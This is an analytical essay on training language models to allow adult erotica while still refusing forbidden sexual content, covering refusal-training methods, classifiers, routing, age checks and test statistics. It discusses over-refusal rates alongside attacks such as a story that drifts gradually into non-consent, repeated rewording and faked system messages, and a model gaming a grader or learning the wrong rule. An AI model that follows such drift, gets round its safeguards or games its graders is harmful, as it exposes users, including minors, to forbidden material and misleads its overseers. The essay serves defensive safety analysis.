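Even if the training stories are sorted perfectly, which requests a model refuses also depends on how the developer trains on them. Developers have tried to make models refuse only part of a topic by training them on similar requests with different correct responses, teaching them written rules, grading their finished replies, and making permission depend on the user.

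Stories that gradually turn into forbidden content are hard for all these methods. Suppose a user asks for a love story about two adults, and the model writes ten instalments of permitted erotica. The user then asks for a series of small changes, and by the fifteenth instalment one character no longer consents. The model should write the early instalments but stop before the story reaches a forbidden category.

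### Training on similar requests

Lu and colleagues found that models treat toxic prompts and their harmless lookalikes alike even before refusal training, so they try to separate the two first. Their method, contrastive refinement, uses 500 toxic prompts and 250 that only sound toxic, without any replies. It changes the model's activations at one middle layer, making them more similar for prompts of the same kind and less similar for prompts of different kinds. The later layers stay fixed. Ordinary refusal training follows.

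The training minimises a quantity called Circle loss. With the researchers' settings, it is

L = (1/N) Σᵢ log(1 + Σₚ e^(−16 αₚ (sᵢₚ − 0.75)) × Σₙ e^(16 αₙ (sᵢₙ − 0.25)))

where N is the number of prompts in a batch and s is the cosine similarity between two prompts' activations. For each prompt i, p runs over prompts of the same kind and n over prompts of the other kind. Pairs of the same kind should have a similarity of at least 0.75, and mixed pairs at most 0.25. The weight α is the distance by which a pair misses its target, and is zero once the pair meets it. A mixed pair with a similarity of 0.65 adds about 13 to its sum, one at 0.45 adds about 1.9, and one that meets the target adds 1. Training therefore concentrates on the pairs that are hardest to tell apart.

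The table shows results for two models. In the second row for each model, the researchers added the same harmless lookalikes to ordinary fine-tuning instead.

| Model | Training | Harmless OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe replies to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Refusal training only | 34% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With lookalikes added | 53% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | With contrastive refinement | 71% | 94% |
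| Llama 3 8B | Refusal training only | 59% | 93% |
| Llama 3 8B | With lookalikes added | 59% | 91% |
| Llama 3 8B | With contrastive refinement | 85% | 91% |

Contrastive refinement cut Qwen's wrongful refusals from 66 to 29 per cent, while unsafe replies rose only from 5 to 6 per cent. However, a grading model rated the refined models' replies better than the plainly trained models' replies only about 46 per cent of the time. The toxic and harmless prompts also came from different collections, so the models may have learned to tell them apart partly by style.

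Chen and colleagues later tested contrastive refinement on three other models, with less success. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised compliance on OR-Bench-Hard by 3 to 7 percentage points but lowered it on XSTest for two of the models. It also made all three less safe. On one set of harmful requests, Google's Gemma gave safe replies 89 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues were promoting a rival method and may not have tuned this one as carefully. But they also started from chat models that had already learned to refuse, whereas Lu and colleagues started from models without that training. If OpenAI retrained a finished model, its starting point was closer to that of Chen and colleagues.

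The rival method, GOAL, combines a similar contrastive loss with a change to the training steps. Suppose g is the gradient from a harmless request that the model tends to refuse, and P projects onto the ten main directions of the gradients from harmful requests. GOAL replaces g with

g − Pg

so that learning to answer the harmless request doesn't move the parameters along those ten directions. The models then answered 70 to 77 per cent of OR-Bench-Hard, compared with 58 to 66 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning, and were as safe or slightly safer. An adult mode could use the same correction to protect the forbidden categories while training on permitted erotica. But OpenAI deliberately trained ChatGPT to refuse erotica, and undoing those refusals may require movement in exactly the directions that GOAL blocks.

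The drifting story would be difficult for either method. A contrastive loss would have to separate two conversations that share fourteen instalments and differ in only a few sentences. Forcing their similarity down to 0.25 could damage the model's representation of what they have in common.

López-Ávila and colleagues train on replies as well as requests, in a method they call boundary-aware self-distillation. From each harmful political request, they generated two new requests on the same subject, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. The model being trained wrote its own replies, with an added instruction to refuse where appropriate, and a second model checked the refusals. In a larger set of harmful requests, 19.88 per cent had no acceptable refusal after the first attempt. Discarding those requests might have removed the hardest examples, so the researchers retried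 them with stronger instructions, after which only 0.20 per cent still had no acceptable refusal.

Apart from the weighting of its two parts, the loss is

L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(refusal | harmful request) + Σ KL(p₀ ‖ p_θ)

The first sum makes refusals of harmful requests more probable. The second preserves the model's existing behaviour on harmless requests by penalising departures from p₀, the original model's reply probabilities.

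As described earlier, adding the harmless half of these pairs greatly reduced wrongful refusals of borderline requests, with a smaller rise in wrongful compliance. In a separate comparison on two models, adding checked examples cut wrongful refusals by 48 and 53 percentage points and raised wrongful compliance by about 3 and 4 points. Training on the model's own answers to general harmless requests, rather than answers from another source, also helped. In one comparison, this cut refusals of XSTest's safe prompts from 15.2 to 5.2 per cent, with a modest increase in unsafe replies elsewhere.

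The second sum would be a problem for an adult mode. If p₀ is a finished ChatGPT model, a model trained to stay close to it on permitted erotica would keep refusing to write it. OpenAI could reverse the roles by training directly on permitted stories and using the KL penalty to preserve refusals of forbidden ones. This seems like a natural adaptation, but the political experiment didn't test it.

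The political pairs are also easier because the model can often tell them apart by whether the user wants an explanation or an argument. In one pair, the first user asks what role Australia's border force played in a refugee policy, and the second asks the model to argue that the force acted maliciously. In an adult mode, both users ask for an explicit story, and only a fact within the story differs. The researchers' harmless training data even includes dark themes presented as fiction, whereas OpenAI's ban on sexual content involving minors applies to fiction too.

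A developer could build training pairs from the drifting story by splitting it at the request where consent disappears. But even error rates like those in the political experiment would add up over a long conversation. If the model wrongly refused 4.16 per cent of permitted requests, a user who asked for 20 permitted instalments would have a 57 per cent chance of at least one needless refusal. If it wrongly answered 12.28 per cent of forbidden requests, a user who tried five different wordings would have a 48 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Both calculations assume that errors are independent, which they probably are not.

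### Written rules

Paired examples show a model where the line is without explaining it. A developer can instead write the rule down and use it in training. OpenAI published two methods of this kind in 2024. The first, rule-based rewards, was the one in which Mu, Helyar and colleagues had a grader check replies against short rules. In simplified form, the reward for a reply is

R = R_help + Σ wᵢ φᵢ

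where R_help is an ordinary helpfulness score, φᵢ is the grader's estimate of how well description i fits the reply, and wᵢ is the weight of that description. A description might be that the reply contains an apology or that it judges the user. On a combined measure of safe replies and harmless requests answered, Mu and colleagues reported a score of 97.1, compared with 91.7 for a model trained on human feedback.

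Rule-based rewards would let OpenAI change a policy by rewriting rules instead of collecting a new set of human judgements. But if the grader wrongly classifies the fifteenth instalment as permitted erotica, it will reward the model for writing it.

The second method, deliberative alignment, trains the model to reason about the policy. OpenAI's researchers gave a reasoning model a request together with the relevant policy and had it think through how the policy applied. They kept the responses that another model, also given the policy, rated highly. They then fine-tuned the model on these responses without the policy in the prompt, so that it would learn to recall the rules. Finally, they trained it with reinforcement learning, using a grader that had the policy. OpenAI reported that this made its models harder to trick into harmful answers and less likely to refuse harmless requests.

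OpenAI still described its reasoning models in similar terms in its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), writing that reasoning lets them "follow specific guidelines and model policies we've set". A system card is a report on a model's tests and safeguards that OpenAI publishes when it releases the model.

Deliberative alignment seems the most promising training method for the drifting story. Before each instalment, a reasoning model could work out who the characters are, how old they are and whether each still consents, then apply the rule to the whole story rather than to the latest small change. This would not help if the policy left its terms undefined, as the Model Spec does with "illegal" sexual activities. It would also require extra computation for every instalment.

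The model may also learn the wrong rule from correct examples. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. It adds that deliberative alignment helps but is "not a complete solution". For example, a model might learn to mention consent in its reasoning because the grader rewards replies that follow from such reasoning, yet base its decision mostly on whether a character sounds willing.

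### Grading the finished story

With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a reward that multiplies a reply's helpfulness by its safety, as part of a method called safe-completions. The GPT-5 system card associates the method with substantially greater helpfulness. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses the safe completion rate as the main measure on hard safety tests. It also reports that the model handles harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and is more helpful with legitimate ones.

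The method was designed largely for requests where a partial answer is useful and safe. For example, a model can explain the general chemistry of fire without giving instructions for starting one. Whether the full answer would be harmful depends on what the user plans to do with it.

Fiction is different because the text itself may be forbidden, whatever the user intends. This makes grading easier in one way, because the grader can judge the story without guessing the user's plans. When permitted erotica drifts toward the limit, the model can also often give a good partial answer. For example, if one character becomes reluctant, the model could have the other notice and stop, which continues the story within the rule. Training a model only to answer or refuse would not teach it to do this.

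But a partial version of a forbidden story can still be forbidden. A sexual scene about a minor is unacceptable even without explicit words, and players of AI Dungeon had already seen a model replace blocked words with euphemisms. The grader also needs to see the earlier instalments, because the fifteenth may look consensual by itself.

A short calculation shows where grading errors would matter most. Suppose that a forbidden story would get a helpfulness score of 1, and that the grader wrongly passes a share q of such stories, giving them a safety score of 1, and gives the rest 0. The expected reward for writing one is q. If the best safe alternative has a helpfulness score of h, training favours the forbidden story whenever

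q > h

If a redirected story scores 0.5, training favours forbidden stories only when the grader misses more than half of them. If the only safe reply is a refusal that scores 0.1, training favours forbidden stories once the grader misses more than one in ten. The grader therefore has to be most accurate where no partial answer is acceptable, above all for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI could reduce this problem by scoring refusals in those categories as fully helpful, but the model might then refuse more permitted requests that resemble forbidden ones.

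The reward also favours replies close to the limit. If users find more explicit instalments more helpful, the most explicit reply that the grader will pass scores highest. Over fifteen instalments, the model could contribute to the drift even if each reply obeyed the rule.

### How OpenAI's newer models score on sexual content

OpenAI's system cards since December 2025 include results that are relevant to these methods. The results are for released ChatGPT models, whose training combines several methods, so they can't show how well any one method works. OpenAI has not connected the results with the adult mode.

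OpenAI released GPT-5.2 in December 2025, the month it had first planned to launch the adult mode. It disclosed that the faster version, GPT-5.2 Instant, "generally refuses fewer requests for mature content", specifically sexualised text. The company treated this as a problem and added safeguards outside the model. It said its tests suggested no effect on other forbidden sexual content or content involving minors.

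On OpenAI's hard test conversations about minors, GPT-5.2 Instant followed the policy 93.5 per cent of the time, down from 95.7 per cent for GPT-5.1 Instant. The reasoning version, GPT-5.2 Thinking, scored 97.0 per cent, up from 93.5 per cent for its predecessor. The Instant model's 2.2-point drop is too small to contradict OpenAI, because GPT-5.1 Instant's score in this category was 3.3 points lower in a later card. The score for sexual content in general rose by a point, so the test did not show the change that OpenAI had noticed.

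OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (3 March 2026) reports a clearer decline on disallowed sexual content, from 92.6 to 86.6 per cent, and OpenAI again relied on safeguards outside the model to catch such content. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) compares four Instant models. The table gives the percentage of hard test conversations in which each model produced nothing the policy forbids.

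| Model | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 93.2 | 92.4 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 94.0 | 90.8 |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 85.7 | 84.5 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 80.6 | 81.0 |

OpenAI built these tests around cases that its earlier models handled badly and ran them without ChatGPT's other safeguards, so the failure rates are weak evidence of how ChatGPT behaves in ordinary use. Some of the additional failures in the first column may also be stories that an adult mode would have allowed, because the policy still barred erotica by default.

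That explanation doesn't account for the fall in the second column, which was almost as large. Spillover would produce this pattern, but OpenAI gave no cause. OpenAI found the fall from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.5 statistically significant in the first column but not in the second. It reported no significance test for the whole series. Scores have also risen sharply, as when GPT-5 Instant's score for sexual content went from 78.2 per cent in August 2025 to 95.1 per cent that October, according to OpenAI's GPT-5.1 card.

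Scores for gore and hate also fell between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 Instant, by 14 and 10 percentage points, while scores for help with violent and non-violent crime rose slightly. The weakness may therefore be in handling text that is itself objectionable, rather than in refusals generally. That would be consistent with the difficulty of applying safe-completions to fiction, though changes in style or training data could have had the same effect.

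OpenAI's reasoning models did better. The system card for the GPT-5.5 reasoning model lists scores above 90 per cent in both sexual categories for every model compared. Reasoning about a written policy may help a model follow it, and GPT-5.5 Instant does little reasoning. However, the two kinds of model also differ in other ways, and graders make mistakes. For example, OpenAI traced a low score for hate in the same card to translation requests that its policy allows.

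### Permission that depends on the user

An adult mode needs one model that answers the same request differently for different users, unless the company runs a separate model for adults. ChatGPT could state that a user is a verified adult in a system message, which users can't edit. Training would then include each request for permitted erotica twice. The version with that statement would be paired with a story, and the version without it would be paired with a reply that declines or leaves out the explicit part.

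OpenAI already trains its models to apply different limits to different users. It built its rules for under-18s into the post-training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. When the model receives a signal that a user is known or predicted to be under 18, it should limit sexual content more strictly and avoid romantic roleplay. It scored higher than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests covering teenage users, including sexual content. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company also trained the model so that it can refuse more requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

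Both conditions make the model stricter, whereas an adult mode would make it more permissive. If the model misses a signal that the user is 15, a child may receive text meant for adults, whereas missing a signal that the user is a verified adult leads only to a needless refusal. A strict default with an exception for verified adults therefore fails more safely, provided that the verification is correct.

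Users might also try to fake the condition, for example by typing text that imitates a system message. OpenAI reports that, in tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.99 per cent of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions. Being fooled by a fake condition now seems less worrying than a model obeying a genuine one too broadly.

The earlier toy model shows how that could happen. Permitted request P scored 3.2 and forbidden request F scored 4, which gave refusal rates of 96 and 98 per cent. If a feature v marks verified adults, the model can cut their refusal rate for P to 5 per cent by giving v a weight of −6.1. But this also lowers the score of F to −2.1, so the model refuses F only 11 per cent of the time for verified adults. It still refuses both requests as often as before for everyone else, so a test without the verified status would not detect the problem.

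The developer can fix this by adding training examples in which v is present and the model refuses F, until the weight of f, the fact that makes F forbidden, rises by 6.1. The model then refuses F 98 per cent of the time for verified adults too. A condition like v can limit the new behaviour to verified adults, but the developer still has to teach the model which stories it may write for them and which are forbidden.

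Verifying that the user is an adult doesn't help when a story drifts towards forbidden content, because the user is the same verified adult in the fifteenth instalment as in the first. It might be more useful for ChatGPT to switch the model to a stricter setting for the rest of the conversation if it detected repeated attempts to move the story towards a forbidden category. OpenAI says its stricter boundary covers more "dual use" risks, meaning knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, but has not said whether it applies to fiction.

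### Which methods have been tested on sexual content

OpenAI's experiments on rule-based rewards and deliberative alignment included erotic content, and the GPT-5 models trained with safe-completions received the scores above. But the policy in these tests generally told the model to avoid explicit erotica, so the results show how often a model stayed within a broad ban. The tests did not measure whether a model could write permitted erotica and still refuse a similar forbidden story. The tests of conditional behaviour cover sexual content for teenagers, where the model is again expected to be more restrictive.

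None of the studies that trained models on similar requests reported separate results for sexual content. Lu and colleagues and Chen and colleagues used general collections of harmful and harmless prompts. López-Ávila and colleagues tested only single requests about politics. They built a second dataset, on religion, but did not use it in any experiment. However, they measured how often the model errs on each side of a line within one topic, which would be the most important measurement for an adult mode. OpenAI could publish the same two percentages for sexual content without releasing any prompts or stories.

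## Filters, separate models and age checks around the model

None of the training methods in the published experiments removed every error, so a company would normally add protection outside the model. Classifiers can check what users ask for and what the model writes. A separate model can handle adults' erotic conversations while the ordinary one keeps its refusals, and an age check can keep erotica away from children. These measures don't change the model everyone else uses, so they cause no spillover there. But the model that writes erotica still has to be taught which stories to refuse.

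### Classifiers on requests and replies

A live classifier works much like a filter for training data, except that it runs while someone is using the product. Checking the request takes little compute, because the system can decline before the model has written anything. But the model can also write a forbidden scene that the user never asked for, as happened in AI Dungeon, and only a check on the reply can catch that.

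A developer can make a classifier stricter without making the model's permitted stories tamer, and can correct the classifier's mistakes without retraining the model. OpenAI already relied on safeguards of this kind when GPT-5.2 Instant began refusing fewer requests for sexualised text. However, a classifier can only block an instalment or send it back for another attempt, while a well-trained model might steer a drifting story back within the rules.

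Timing is also a problem, because chatbots usually display a reply as the model writes it. OpenAI's moderation guide for outside developers says that the scores for such a reply arrive only when it is complete. By then the user may have read it. A product could hold back each instalment until the check finishes, but users would have to wait. It could also check the growing text every few sentences, but this takes more computation, and the fact that makes a scene forbidden may come at the end.

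### How much a second layer adds

Suppose that the model answers one in 1,000 forbidden requests and that a classifier catches 95 per cent of forbidden stories. The chance that a forbidden request gets past both is

P(both miss) = P(model misses) × P(classifier misses, given that the model missed)

If the model and the classifier make their errors independently, the rate at which both fail is 0.001 × 0.05, or one in 20,000. But the forbidden stories that reach the classifier are those the model failed to recognise, and the classifier may well miss them too, as can happen with two filters for training data. If the classifier catches only half of what the model misses, the rate is one in 2,000.

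All the rates in this table are invented.

| Forbidden requests the model answers | Share of those answers the classifier catches | Forbidden requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 95% | 1 in 2,000 |
| All | 95% | 1 in 20 |

The shared errors in the second row are as harmful as a tenfold increase in the model's failure rate. The last row, for a model that never refuses, shows why a company could not rely on the classifier alone.

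An ordinary test of the classifier could easily miss errors it shares with the model. The model in the first two rows answers 100 out of 100,000 forbidden requests. If the developer tested the classifier on forbidden stories matching all 100,000 requests, catching 50 instead of 95 of the stories for those 100 would lower its overall score by less than 0.05 percentage points. The developer would have to test the classifier separately on the cases the model got wrong.

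False alarms limit how strict the classifier can be. In the earlier example, 100 of ten million erotic conversations a week contain forbidden material. A classifier that catches 95 of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest will flag about 100,000 conversations, of which only one in 1,050 contains forbidden material. People could not review that many every week, and AI Dungeon's players objected strongly when staff read their private stories. Automatically blocking every flagged conversation would interrupt about 100,000 permitted ones.

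### The classifiers OpenAI has published

OpenAI's moderation model, which is free for developers to use, scores a text from 0 to 1 in each of 13 categories. Two of them concern sex. "Sexual" covers content meant to arouse, and "sexual/minors" covers sexual content that includes anyone under 18. No category specifically covers non-consensual acts, incest or bestiality, the last two of which Axios named in its account of OpenAI's technical problems.

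An adult mode would have to allow high "sexual" scores, since permitted erotica should receive them. The only forbidden sexual content that the moderation model would then specifically flag is content involving minors. A violent assault might raise the violence score, but a scene in which one character blackmails another into sex might not. OpenAI has written that its classifiers assess text, images and audio in real time. The classifiers inside ChatGPT may use finer categories than the public ones.

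OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives a score of 0.950 for "sexual", the highest of the 13 categories, and 0.872 for "sexual/minors". The score is the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises the trade-off across all thresholds between precision (the share of flagged texts that belong in the category) and recall (the share of the category's texts that the classifier flags). A perfect classifier scores 1. Because the score combines precision and recall, 0.872 does not mean that the classifier misses 12.8 per cent of the texts in that category. Scores also depend on how common each category is in the test data. The tests date from September 2024 and used public data rather than conversations with an erotic chatbot, so they are a poor guide to how the classifier would perform in an adult mode.

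Two weeks after Altman announced erotica for adults, OpenAI released a tool that seems better suited to filtering it than a traditional classifier. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two downloadable reasoning models that take a written policy and a text, then return a label and the reasoning behind it. A traditional classifier has to infer the policy from thousands of labelled examples. With gpt-oss-safeguard, a developer could write a rule about incest or coercion and apply it without first collecting forbidden stories as training examples. The models can also classify a whole chat, which would help with a story that drifts towards forbidden content. OpenAI's technical report describes them as text-only, which would be enough for the planned adult mode.

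OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which can also be slow and require a lot of computation. In some recent launches, such reasoning used as much as 16 per cent of all computation. For biology and self-harm, OpenAI reduces this by running small, fast classifiers first and passing only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner, its internal version of the tool. That would reduce computation much less in an adult mode, where nearly every conversation would be relevant. Like deliberative alignment, the tool depends on a policy that defines its terms.

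OpenAI says it often launches new models with stricter policies and adjusts those policies as it learns about the risks. It could have launched an adult mode the same way, for example by blocking every story in which a character's age was unclear. That would have frustrated many adults, but OpenAI could have relaxed the policy later without retraining the model.

The child-safety image classifier that OpenAI released in November 2026 would help much less, since it could check pictures that users upload but not stories. OpenAI (2026) published it with a model card, a document on how the classifier works and where it falls short. ROOST, a non-profit that built the classifier into its own free software, reports in *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) that the card lists weaker results for images of the youngest children and for some demographic groups.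 The card also explains why the share of correct flags can be very different in real use than in a test, which is again the problem of false alarms.

OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced the tool together with interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. In a text conversation, such a warning might discourage someone from repeatedly rewording a forbidden request until it succeeds.

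### A separate model for adult conversations

OpenAI could also have trained a second model to write erotica and left the main ChatGPT model unchanged. It is unclear whether OpenAI planned to do this. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which retells the Financial Times report, mentions an "erotic model" called Citron mode, but the phrase may just be a loose description of the feature.

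In October 2025 OpenAI described a router in ChatGPT that sends sensitive parts of a conversation, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model even if the user has selected another model. A similar router could send an adult's request for a love scene to an erotica model and everything else to the ordinary one.

With this design, training on erotica could weaken the second model's refusals without affecting a teenager using the main model. OpenAI could also build the second model from an early copy that had never learned to refuse, so there would be no refusals to undo.

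A separate erotica model would still have to refuse forbidden stories while writing permitted ones that closely resemble them. If it started without refusals, OpenAI would have to teach it every refusal. It would also need protections unrelated to erotica, because a user might mention suicidal thoughts in the middle of a story. The erotica model would have to respond well, or the router would have to recognise the change and switch models in time.

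The router would also make mistakes. If it sent an explicit request to the ordinary model, the user would get a needless refusal. It could do much more harm by sending a rape survivor's question about her own experience to a model trained to write arousing scenes. A novelist whose book had one explicit chapter might also notice the prose change when the router switched models.

Maintaining two models would be expensive too. OpenAI went from GPT-5.2 in December 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, with several models in between. It would have had to repeat the erotica training and testing for each new model or let the adult version fall behind. A cheaper option is an adapter, a small set of extra parameters that the system loads only for certain conversations. The ordinary model stays the same for everyone else, but the adapter has to be retrained when the underlying model changes, and spillover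 can still occur when the two are combined.

### Predicting and verifying users' ages

An age gate restricts erotica to adult users but doesn't check the ages of the characters, so an adult could pass the gate and still ask for a forbidden story about a child.

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18 from the user's stated age, how long the account has existed, when the person is active and how they use ChatGPT over time. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the protections for minors. Adults misclassified as minors can prove their age with a selfie through Persona, an outside verification company.

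OpenAI's age-check system at one point classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults, according to the Wall Street Journal's investigation as retold by Engadget. About 100 million people under 18 used ChatGPT each week, so that rate would mean 12 million minors classed as adults. All of them might have passed the age check, though probably far fewer would have asked for erotica. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performed to industry standards and that no such system would ever be completely foolproof.

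Other outlets give a figure of about 10 per cent, but they disagree about where it came from and what it measures. The Next Web, retelling the Financial Times, reports an error rate of about 10 per cent in internal tests and interprets this as one in ten users potentially being misclassified, which would include adults classed as minors. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* puts the rate above 10 per cent, while Futurism attributes a similar figure to the Journal. These may be loose versions of the same measurement, so they don't show that the system improved from 12 to 10 per cent.

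If OpenAI had demanded stronger evidence that users were adults, it would have let fewer minors through but misclassified more adults. Suppose that a stricter threshold halved the error for minors from 12 to 6 per cent and wrongly restricted another 5 per cent of adults. With an assumed 800 million adult users, it would protect 6 million more minors and require 40 million more adults to verify their age. In early 2026, TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported complaints from adults whom the system had put in the teen experience and who worried about their privacy if they had to correct the mistake.

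Altman had promised erotica for "verified" adults, which suggests more than a prediction of age. According to The Next Web, however, OpenAI's approach relied on prediction instead of strict identity checks. If everyone who wanted the adult mode had to show an identity document, a minor would have to deceive the verification company, not just use ChatGPT the way an adult would. But many adults might not want to show their passport to read erotica, even though, according to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the document or selfie within seven days and never passes it to OpenAI.

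Verification also has a weakness, because OpenAI stops running age prediction on an account once the user has verified their age. If a parent verifies an account and a 14-year-old later uses it, the system will keep treating the user as an adult, even if the conversations sound like a teenager's.

No newer error rate seems to be public. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens and began automatically enrolling every user it could identify as under 18 (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). As of November, OpenAI conceded on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gave no figure. The Journal's 12 per cent describes an early version of the system and may be well out of date.

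### Erotica for accounts registered to minors in April 2025

Knowing a user's age doesn't protect minors if the model writes erotica for them anyway. In April 2025, six months before Altman announced erotica for adults, the technology news site TechCrunch tested ChatGPT's safeguards and found that it would write graphic erotica. It did so even for accounts registered to minors, including one for a fictional 13-year-old, according to the South African technology site htxt.co.za, which reported on TechCrunch's test.

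An OpenAI spokesperson said that the Model Spec clearly restricted erotica to narrow contexts, that a bug had allowed responses outside those guidelines, and that the company was deploying a fix. The spokesperson did not say whether the fault lay in the model's training, a classifier or a product setting. The company's explanation did not connect the bug with the changes OpenAI had made to the Model Spec two months earlier.

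Better age prediction would not have prevented this, because the accounts already had a minor's age on them. The rules also barred the model from writing such erotica for adults, so it should have refused regardless of the user's age. Neither the model's refusals nor the safeguards around it stopped the replies. An adult mode would allow erotica for adults but not for minors, so a similar bug could give a 13-year-old erotica that the model had been trained to write well.

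ChatGPT seems to have become more reliable on this point since then. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which the Youth AI Safety Institute updated in October 2026, describes a test that used more than 4,000 prompts before and after the teen version launched. ChatGPT still refused explicit sexual roleplay, though the institute rated the product an "unacceptable risk" because several other protections failed, such as alerts to parents about suicidal thoughts. The test is only partly relevant to an adult mode, in which the model would have to refuse teenagers what it readily wrote for adults.

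### Why rivals' sexual chatbots don't settle the question

When Altman made his announcement, Fortune (2025) noted that rivals including xAI had already introduced more sexually explicit companions. These products show that a chatbot can write erotica, but not whether OpenAI exaggerated the difficulty of doing so while still refusing forbidden content. To judge that, we would need to know how often the rival chatbots write forbidden material, and none of the companies seems to have published that figure.

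The best-known failures at xAI concern Grok's fake sexual images. Axios reported that users could still create sexualised images of people without their consent after xAI had issued a safety patch. Tangermann's *Details Emerge About OpenAI's "Adult Mode"* reported in March 2026 that three teenagers were suing xAI over the spread of child sexual abuse material. Users made many of the fake images by having Grok undress real people in photographs. A text-only product can't do this, which is one reason OpenAI gave up images for its adult mode. The image failures are therefore weak evidence of how well Grok's limits hold when it writes a story.

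Replika, a companion app made by Luka, is a closer comparison because its users mostly exchange text with it. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Luka to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority found that the app did not verify ages or block users who said they were minors. Luka removed erotic roleplay that month, then restored it in March for people who had joined before February. In 2025 the authority fined the company €5 million and found that the age checks it had since added were still inadequate. The case documents a failure to keep minors out, but not how often Replika wrote forbidden scenes for adults.

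Meta had a similar problem with minors. In April 2025, htxt.co.za reported that the Wall Street Journal had tested Meta's chatbot over several months and got it to talk explicitly, including in voices that imitated celebrities and with accounts registered to minors. *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* reports that Meta later promised to update its chatbots to avoid simulated sexual conversations with minors. Among text products, AI Dungeon remains the best-documented case of a model introducing forbidden scenes itself.

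Rivals may also have faced the same difficulty and accepted more failures. The Next Web described the market for AI erotica as one of smaller companies under less scrutiny. A small service receiving 10,000 forbidden requests a week and letting one in 20,000 succeed would produce about one forbidden story every two weeks, and quite possibly nobody would report it. At the same failure rate, a service receiving ten million such requests a week would produce 500 forbidden stories a week.

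## Testing whether the forbidden categories stay refused

Before releasing an adult mode, a company would need to know how often the retrained model refuses permitted stories and how often it writes forbidden ones. The second rate is much harder to measure because the failures may be very rare and can appear late in a long conversation, and because the law restricts some of the tests.

### Two error rates that belong together

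The two figures are

wrongful refusal rate = permitted requests refused / permitted requests tested

wrongful compliance rate = forbidden requests answered / forbidden requests tested

A developer can eliminate wrongful compliance by making a model refuse every request, or wrongful refusals by making it answer every request. So a developer who reports only that a model refused 99.9 per cent of forbidden requests has not shown that it can write a love scene.

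A single accuracy score for permitted and forbidden requests can be misleading. If a test contains 9,900 permitted requests and 100 forbidden ones, a model that answers everything gets 99 per cent right. Averaging results across the forbidden categories is risky too, because a good average could hide a bad result on sexual content involving minors.

The rates also depend on which requests the developer chooses. Almost any model can tell a honeymoon scene from a blatant request for child abuse, so to find out whether the model has learned the rule, the developer needs pairs of requests that differ only in a character's age or consent. The test also needs to count a merely suggestive reply to a permitted request as a failure.

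### How little a clean test proves

Suppose that a model wrongly answers a share p of forbidden requests. The chance that n independent tests turn up no failure is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A developer who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be without making that result surprising. By convention, "surprising" means a chance below 5 per cent. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

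p ≈ 3/n

By the statistical rule of three, after 3,000 tests with no failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. The last column below assumes, for illustration, that users send 10 million forbidden requests a day.

| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day that the bound still allows |
|---|---|---|
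| 300 | 1 in 100 | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 100 |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far lower than the bound, but the developer can't know that from the test. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n.

Real tests usually prove less than the formula suggests. Three thousand prompts that reword the same 30 plots are not independent, because a model that handles one version of a plot correctly will probably handle the others. The bound also applies only to requests like those in the test, and users will invent different kinds.

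People are unlikely to read 300,000 stories, so another model has to grade most of them. If this grader detects only half of the forbidden stories, the bound doubles to 6/n. If it also wrongly flags 1 per cent of acceptable replies, people have to check about 3,000 false alarms in a test of 300,000 to find the few real failures.

### What OpenAI's scores measure

OpenAI's models came to answer almost everything in its older "standard" safety test correctly, so the test was no longer useful for detecting small changes, as OpenAI wrote in the July 2025 system card for ChatGPT agent. The company now relies mainly on "production benchmarks," which are based on difficult conversations from real use.

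OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for that model's August update, reports newer results from these benchmarks. OpenAI tested each model at its lowest reasoning setting because most people use that setting. The table gives the percentage of replies that contained nothing the policy disallows. The last column comes from a separate test against the stricter rules for teenagers, which OpenAI first published in this card.

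| Model | Sexual content | Sexual content involving minors | Sexual content, users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 88.8 | 87.2 | not given |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.6 | 82.9 | 88.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 98.9 | 99.1 | 95.8 |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 97.0 | 93.9 | 96.2 |
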